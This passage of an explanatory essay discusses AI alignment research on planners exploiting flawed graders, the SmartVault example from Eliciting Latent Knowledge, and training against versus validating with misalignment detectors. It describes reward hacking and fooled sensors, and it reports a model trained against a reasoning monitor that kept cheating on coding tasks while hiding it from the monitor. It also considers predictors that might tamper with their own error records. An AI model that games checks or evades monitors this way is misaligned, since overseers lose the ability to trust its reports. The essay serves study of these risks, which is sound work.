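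Many published scores also rely on true values to pick the best design. In Yao and colleagues' tests on TF Bind 8, the single design from gradient ascent scored 0.43, slightly below the best record, while the best of its 128 designs scored 0.98. Finding that design required looking up the true values of all 128. A laboratory that can measure 128 proteins can choose a design this way, but a homeowner can't, because they can carry out only one renovation.

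Restraining the planner can still change what a user has to measure. To show directly that at most 1% of a planner's picks are dangerous, a user needs about 300 picks carried out without an accident. With a quantilizer at q = 0.1, it is enough to show that at most 0.1% of the trusted actions are dangerous, which takes about 3,000 past cases without an accident. These are ordinary cases that may already be on record, and nobody has to carry out a risky plan to get them.

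## What follows for AI agents that choose plans by their predicted outcome?

The planners in the experiments above were simple, and a person could check a result by seeing whether the drawer was open. Researchers in AI alignment, who study how to make AI systems do what people intend, ask what happens when an agent's plans are too complicated for people to judge. They mostly reason about agents that did not exist when they wrote, and the experiments test only some of the steps in that reasoning.

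### A perfect forecast of the wrong thing

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) describes an imaginary building, the SmartVault, which protects a diamond. It has a camera and many devices too complicated for the owner to operate. A predictor takes the camera's view and a proposed sequence of actions, and forecasts what the camera will show. People rate some of the forecast videos, and another model learns to predict their ratings. A planner then searches for the actions whose forecast video gets the best predicted rating.

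The owner can't follow the more complicated plans and has to judge them by the video. Suppose a thief is on the way and the planner has two plans:

| Plan | Chance that the camera shows a diamond | Chance that the diamond is safe |
|---|---|---|
| Lock the doors | 95% | 95% |
| Put a photograph of the diamond in front of the camera | 99% | 40% |

A perfect predictor gives the figures in the middle column, so the planner chooses the photograph. A worse predictor that had not learned how a photograph looks to a camera might give the second plan only 50%, and the planner would then lock the doors. The better predictor leads to a worse outcome for the owner because it correctly predicts that the photograph will work.

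Checks that use the same camera fail too. The predictor's test-set accuracy is high because the held-out videos come from that camera. If the owner carries out the plan, the new video matches the forecast, and the owner can't find out that the diamond is gone without opening the vault.

The homeowner who wanted a quick sale had a similar problem, since the model predicted price. But past sales would have shown that a higher price often doesn't mean a faster sale. In the vault's ordinary records, by contrast, what the camera shows almost always matches whether the diamond is there, and mismatches occur mainly under plans that a capable planner finds. Zhang and Li's PushT test, in which distance to the goal image was a poor measure of success, was a mild version of the problem.

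Christiano and colleagues think that installing several independent sensors is sensible but not enough. If each of three cameras wrongly shows a safe diamond 1% of the time, for unrelated reasons, all three will be wrong together one time in a million. That figure assumes the errors are accidental, but a planner that searches for a good picture on all three cameras may find one action that fakes all three pictures, such as replaying old footage through a shared cable. Developers could avoid building such planners, but Christiano and colleagues expect strong incentives to build them if they work well.

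### Asking the predictor what it knows

The predictor must represent any tampering with the camera somewhere in its calculations to forecast the resulting picture correctly. Christiano and colleagues want to train a "reporter", an extra output of the same network that answers questions such as whether the diamond is still on its pedestal. An honest reporter would let people reject the photograph without understanding the rest of the plan. But the training examples have to come from scenes simple enough for people to know the right answer.

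Two different kinds of reporter could do well on those examples. A direct translator converts the predictor's internal picture of the room into an answer. For example, if the predictor tracks what is at each position, the translator looks up where the diamond is. A human simulator works out what a person watching the forecast video would believe.

Both reporters give the right answer in every simple scene, so an engineer can't distinguish them using the training data or a held-out set of simple scenes. They disagree when the video would mislead a person, which is when the owner needs the reporter. If people also mislabel 100 scenes out of 10,000, a perfect simulator of those people matches all 10,000 labels and a perfect translator matches only 9,900, so an engineer who keeps the reporter that matches more labels keeps the wrong one.

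This is a thought experiment, and Christiano and colleagues say it is not obvious which reporter the training would produce. They look for any plausible case in which a training strategy fails. Their main case assumes that the predictor reasons with a Bayesian network, a diagram of variables linked by probabilities. They acknowledge that a real predictor would be messier, but doubt that this would make honesty easier to train. The argument shows that good answers to easy questions don't guarantee honest answers to hard ones, but not how often the lack of a guarantee would matter.

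### Agents that aim for a high grade

The vault's planner does not care about the diamond, only about the rating of the video. Alex Turner, an alignment researcher who writes online as TurnTrout, argued in a series of posts that this is a mistake in the design of the agent, and that a better rating model won't fix it. The first post, *Don't design agents which exploit adversarial inputs* (Turner and Baker, 2022), argues roughly as follows:

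1. An actor proposes plans and a grader scores them. The grader can be a trained model, a person's judgement or a formula. The actor's only aim is a high grade.
2. Any grader that people can realistically build overrates some plans.
3. The number of possible plans grows exponentially with their length. With 10 choices at each of 20 steps there are already 10²⁰, so some badly overrated plans almost certainly exist.
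4. An actor that looks for the highest grade is therefore looking for those plans.
5. A more capable actor is better at finding them, so the grader would have to be right about every plan that the actor can think of.

Turner and Baker conclude that developers should build an agent that wants diamonds rather than one that wants its plans to get high grades for producing diamonds. They illustrate the difference with a mother who wants her son to work hard at school. In one version, he cares about doing whatever she would rate as hard work. She has a crush on the gym teacher and unknowingly gives higher ratings to plans that involve being near the teacher. As the son gets better at predicting her ratings, he spends more time near the teacher and less on his work. In the other version, he cares about working hard, so her crush gives him no reason to change his plans.

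Turner and Baker expect the same failure even with simple goals, such as petting dogs or playing noughts and crosses, if the actor is highly capable and can choose among a wide range of real-world plans. They also doubt that shrinkage can correct the winner's curse here, because a wide search will find the plans for which the estimate of the grader's error is wrong.

*Don't align agents to evaluations of plans* (2022), Turner's second post, clarifies that developers may still use a grader in training. Rewarding an agent when it touches a diamond can produce an agent that wants diamonds. Turner objects to an agent whose own aim is a high grade. He is about 95% confident that nobody will train a grader that is secure against an actor of similar intelligence, and about 90% confident that this holds even if the grader is reasonably smarter than the actor. The post extends the argument to eliciting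 latent knowledge. Even if the vault had an honest reporter, an agent that aimed to make it answer "yes, the diamond is there" would still search for the reporter's mistakes.

### Can a capable agent avoid grading its plans?

In the comments on the first post, several readers objected that people also choose plans more or less by evaluating them, and that there is no other known route to very capable AI. Turner replied that people use evaluations without making a high evaluation their goal. Someone planning a trip to the shops thinks of perhaps three options and picks one that seems good, rather than searching for the plan they would rate highest.

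Turner's alternative is an agent whose values guide what it thinks about next. A third post argues that such an agent will avoid plans likely to fool it, because being fooled would lead to fewer diamonds. The post includes a program that starts with an empty plan, samples five changes, accepts the first one predicted to lead to more diamonds, and repeats until it finds no improvement.

This program is still a planner in the sense used here. Each round is a very weak search, but many rounds can add up to a strong one, as they do in the cross-entropy method. The protection would have to come from the agent's ability to foresee which lines of thought will mislead it. Turner admits that the program leaves a lot out, and that an agent with bad values would remain dangerous. If training gives the agent a slightly wrong idea of what a diamond is, it will pursue the wrong thing, and its developers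 will be no better off than if it had exploited a grader.

Wei Dai, a computer scientist, made two further objections in the same discussion. One was that an AI that searches less thoroughly may lose an economic competition with an equally capable AI that searches as hard as it can. Turner thinks the opposite is more likely, because an agent that considers every plan has to spend effort protecting its judgement from the plans it generates.

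Dai also pointed out that limited search is not obviously safe. People consider few plans and still join cults and adopt disastrous ideologies. An AI that thought as much as a whole society might come across dangerous ideas as often as a society does. Turner answered that in most such cases other people had designed the ideas to win converts, but he accepted that dangerous thoughts may be more common than assumed in the original argument.

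Other commenters proposed replacing the search for the single best plan with random sampling that favours good ones. One of them sketched a connection between the two. If p(x) is the probability that a plan comes to mind and U(x) is its grade, the distribution π that maximises

E_π[U(x)] − λ KL(π‖p)

is proportional to p(x) exp(U(x)/λ). Sampling from it therefore maximises the average grade minus a charge for departing from ordinary plans. Everything then depends on λ. A plan whose grade is 10λ higher than another's gets an extra weight of e¹⁰, or about 22,000, which can easily outweigh its strangeness. Bakshi and Bose's robot planner used exponential weights of this kind, and it exploited the predictor when they set λ very low.

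*Soft optimization makes the value target bigger* (2023) proposes limiting the search according to how reliable the agent's idea of its goal is. It uses a quantilizer, whose limit on harm also applies to the grader's errors. If the average size of the errors over all the trusted actions is at most ε, their average size over the top-scoring fraction q is at most ε/q. Suppose that grades are normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and that ε is 0.1. The average true value of the top-scoring actions is then at least 0.9 when q = 0.2, but the bound doesn't guarantee any improvement when q = 0.01. The post acknowledges that restricting a planner in this way makes it less useful.

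The experiments support part of Turner's case, because search found errors in trained models, sometimes when their test-set accuracy was high. But several of the planners that Tian and colleagues tested lost few or none of their working plans after 30 rounds, so moderate search against an imperfect grader can be harmless. Inferring from those planners that an actor would defeat every grader is an extrapolation, and Turner's percentages are personal estimates.

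*RL and search is a terrifying way to build AGI* restates the danger for any agent that chooses actions by search or reinforcement learning. One example is an evolved program that played five-in-a-row on an unlimited board and won by requesting moves so far away that its opponent crashed. The post also says that the argument mostly doesn't apply to today's language models, because they learn mainly by imitating human text. They are only partly exempt, since developers also train them on the ratings of preference models, as in the experiments of Gao and colleagues.

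### Training against a detector, or saving it for the end

Suppose developers have a test that detects misaligned AI, meaning AI that pursues something other than what they intended. They could penalize the model during training for failing the test, or train without the test and use it only to decide whether to keep the finished model. *Validating against a misalignment detector is very different to training against one* (MacDermott, 2025) argues that these two uses have very different results.

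In MacDermott's example, developers have a list of training ideas, and a random idea from the list produces an aligned model 10% of the time. The test passes 90% of aligned models and 10% of misaligned ones. But it is easy to get around, because every misaligned model that fails is only a small adjustment away from a misaligned model that passes. For 1,000 models, the numbers are:

| | Aligned | Misaligned | Aligned share |
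|---|---|---|---|
| All models, trained without the test | 100 | 900 | 10% |
| Those that pass the finished test | 90 | 90 | 50% |
| Those that pass after training on the test, if training only hides the problem | 100 | 900 | 10% |

Developers who discard each model that fails the test and try another random idea end up with an aligned model half the time, after an average of 5.6 attempts. If they train on the test instead, every model passes, so passing is no evidence that a model is aligned.

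Keeping the test out of training preserves its value as evidence, because nothing in training responded to it. A misaligned model can then pass only by luck. Selecting the models that pass is also weak selection. Since 18% pass, it makes any particular model at most 5.6 times (1/0.18) as likely as before, a change of 1.7 nats. If one training run in 10,000 produced a model that could reliably fool the test, such models would make up at most about 5.6 in 10,000 of those that pass. Training on the test, by contrast, can adjust a model at every step to improve its test result.

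MacDermott compares this with looking for a French speaker by asking people to translate "I want a million pounds". Asking strangers in the street works well, but putting up a poster that offers a million pounds for the translation doesn't, because anyone who sees it can look up the answer.

The 50% follows from the assumptions, but the 10% does not, as MacDermott acknowledges, because nobody can be sure what the penalty would do to the training. It might correct some models instead of hiding their faults. Without the penalty, 810 of the 900 misaligned models would fail the test. If training on the test corrects a fraction c of those and hides the problem in the rest, the aligned share becomes

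(100 + 810c)/1,000.

This reaches 50% at c = 0.49, so in this example, training on the test is the better choice if it fixes more than about half of the faults the test detects.

*When is it better to train on the alignment proxy*, a reply to MacDermott, makes the general point with Bayes' rule:

odds(aligned | pass) = odds(aligned) × Pr(pass | aligned)/Pr(pass | misaligned).

Keeping the test out of training protects the ratio on the right, while training on it may raise the odds that a model is aligned in the first place. A test that is easy to fool at the end of training might still guide a model in a good direction early on, when it is too weak to fool anyone. According to the reply, a developer whose training runs each cost billions of dollars may also be unable to throw away five of them.

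### What if the ideas fail together?

Both the 50% and the advice to keep trying assume that each new idea has its own 10% chance of working. Commenters on MacDermott's post and on the reply objected that the ideas come from the same community and may all share the same flaw. At the extreme, there is a 10% chance that every idea works and a 90% chance that none does. The meaning of a pass then depends on what happened before it:

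| Result | Independent ideas | Ideas that all work or all fail |
|---|---|---|
| First model passes | 50% aligned | 50% aligned |
| One failure, then a pass | 50% | 10% |
| Two failures, then a pass | 50% | 1.2% |

In the second case, developers who keep trying until something passes will end up with an aligned model 10% of the time, the same rate as with no test. They can do better by treating early failures as evidence against the whole list and stopping.

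A weak test doesn't help much either. If only 1% of models are aligned and they are twice as likely to pass as the others, a pass raises the chance that a model is aligned to only 2%. MacDermott suggests combining several independent detectors. Seven detectors as weak as this one would raise the chance to 56%, but only if their mistakes are unrelated, which is as hard to establish here as it was for learned judges. In practice, developers also use the results of earlier tests to choose their next idea, so even a test they save for the end gradually becomes less informative.

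Researchers still disagree about how many measures to keep out of training. *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023) argues that a helper model is easier to exploit when it supplies the training signal than when it checks something largely independent of the training goal. *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* (2026) points out that all current alignment training uses imperfect measures, such as whether an answer looks good to a judge. It favours training on some measures and reserving others for evaluation, and suggests that strong and varied measures may be safe to train on.

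The post also describes direct evidence of the danger. In an OpenAI experiment, a model trained against a monitor of its written reasoning kept cheating on coding tasks without making this obvious in the reasoning. In a related case, training on a learned score made Luo and colleagues' robot open the wrong drawer more often. These experiments show that training on a detector can hide or even increase a fault, but not that it usually does. Nobody has measured the fractions in MacDermott's example.

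### Forecasts that make themselves true

A test on new cases assumes that the forecast did not influence the result. Suppose the town's price model becomes so popular that buyers refuse to pay much more than it predicts. If a house would have sold for V without a forecast, and the model publishes a forecast F, the sale price might be

S = (1 − k)V + kF,

where k measures how closely buyers follow the model. The apparent error is then

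F − S = (1 − k)(F − V).

With V = $320,000, F = $280,000 and k = 0.9, the house sells for $284,000. The forecast was $40,000 too low but appears to be only $4,000 off, and the owner has lost $36,000. At k = 1 every forecast looks perfect. The later sale depends on the predictor, so it is not a ground-truth check. If the developers add the sale to their training data, the next version of the model will learn the lower price. Conversely, a forecast of heavy traffic may keep drivers at home and look wrong afterwards, although it was right about what would have happened without it.

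Choosing predictors by their apparent accuracy makes the problem worse. If a company tries ten price models in ten similar towns and keeps the one with the smallest apparent error, it may be choosing the model that buyers trust most.

*Counterfactual Oracles = online supervised learning with random selection of training episodes* (Dai, 2019) describes a remedy in which the predictor answers every question, and a random draw then decides which answers stay hidden. For those cases, the developers wait for the true result and use it for training. The predictor's answers can't depend on which ones will be hidden, so the hidden cases are a fair sample of all its forecasts.

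In the town, the developers could hide the forecasts for 100 randomly chosen houses until those houses had sold. If individual errors have a standard deviation of $40,000, the average error has a standard error of $4,000, so an average bias of $40,000 would be obvious. Comparing the sale prices with those of houses with public forecasts would also show how much the forecasts move prices. Public forecasts may still affect the 100 sales, though, because a buyer may look up the forecast for the house next door.

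People acting on a forecast are enough to create the feedback, even without advanced AI. A more speculative worry is that a predictor could come to steer events towards its own predictions. In the comments on Dai's post, one reader described a training method that replaces a model at random whenever it fails and keeps it whenever it succeeds. Over a long enough run, this method would favour any model that makes its own future successes more likely, by whatever means. Paul Christiano replied that ordinary training methods have no obvious mechanism of this kind, because they improve performance on one case at a time.

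Turner raised a different objection there, that even a hidden answer is stored on a physical computer, and a capable predictor might interfere with the system that computes its error. Dai agreed that this leaves a problem. Training could produce a model that tries to match the true result, or one that tries to make the recorded error small. The two behave identically as long as interference is impossible, so we can't tell them apart by their training results, just as we couldn't tell the vault's two reporters apart using simple scenes.
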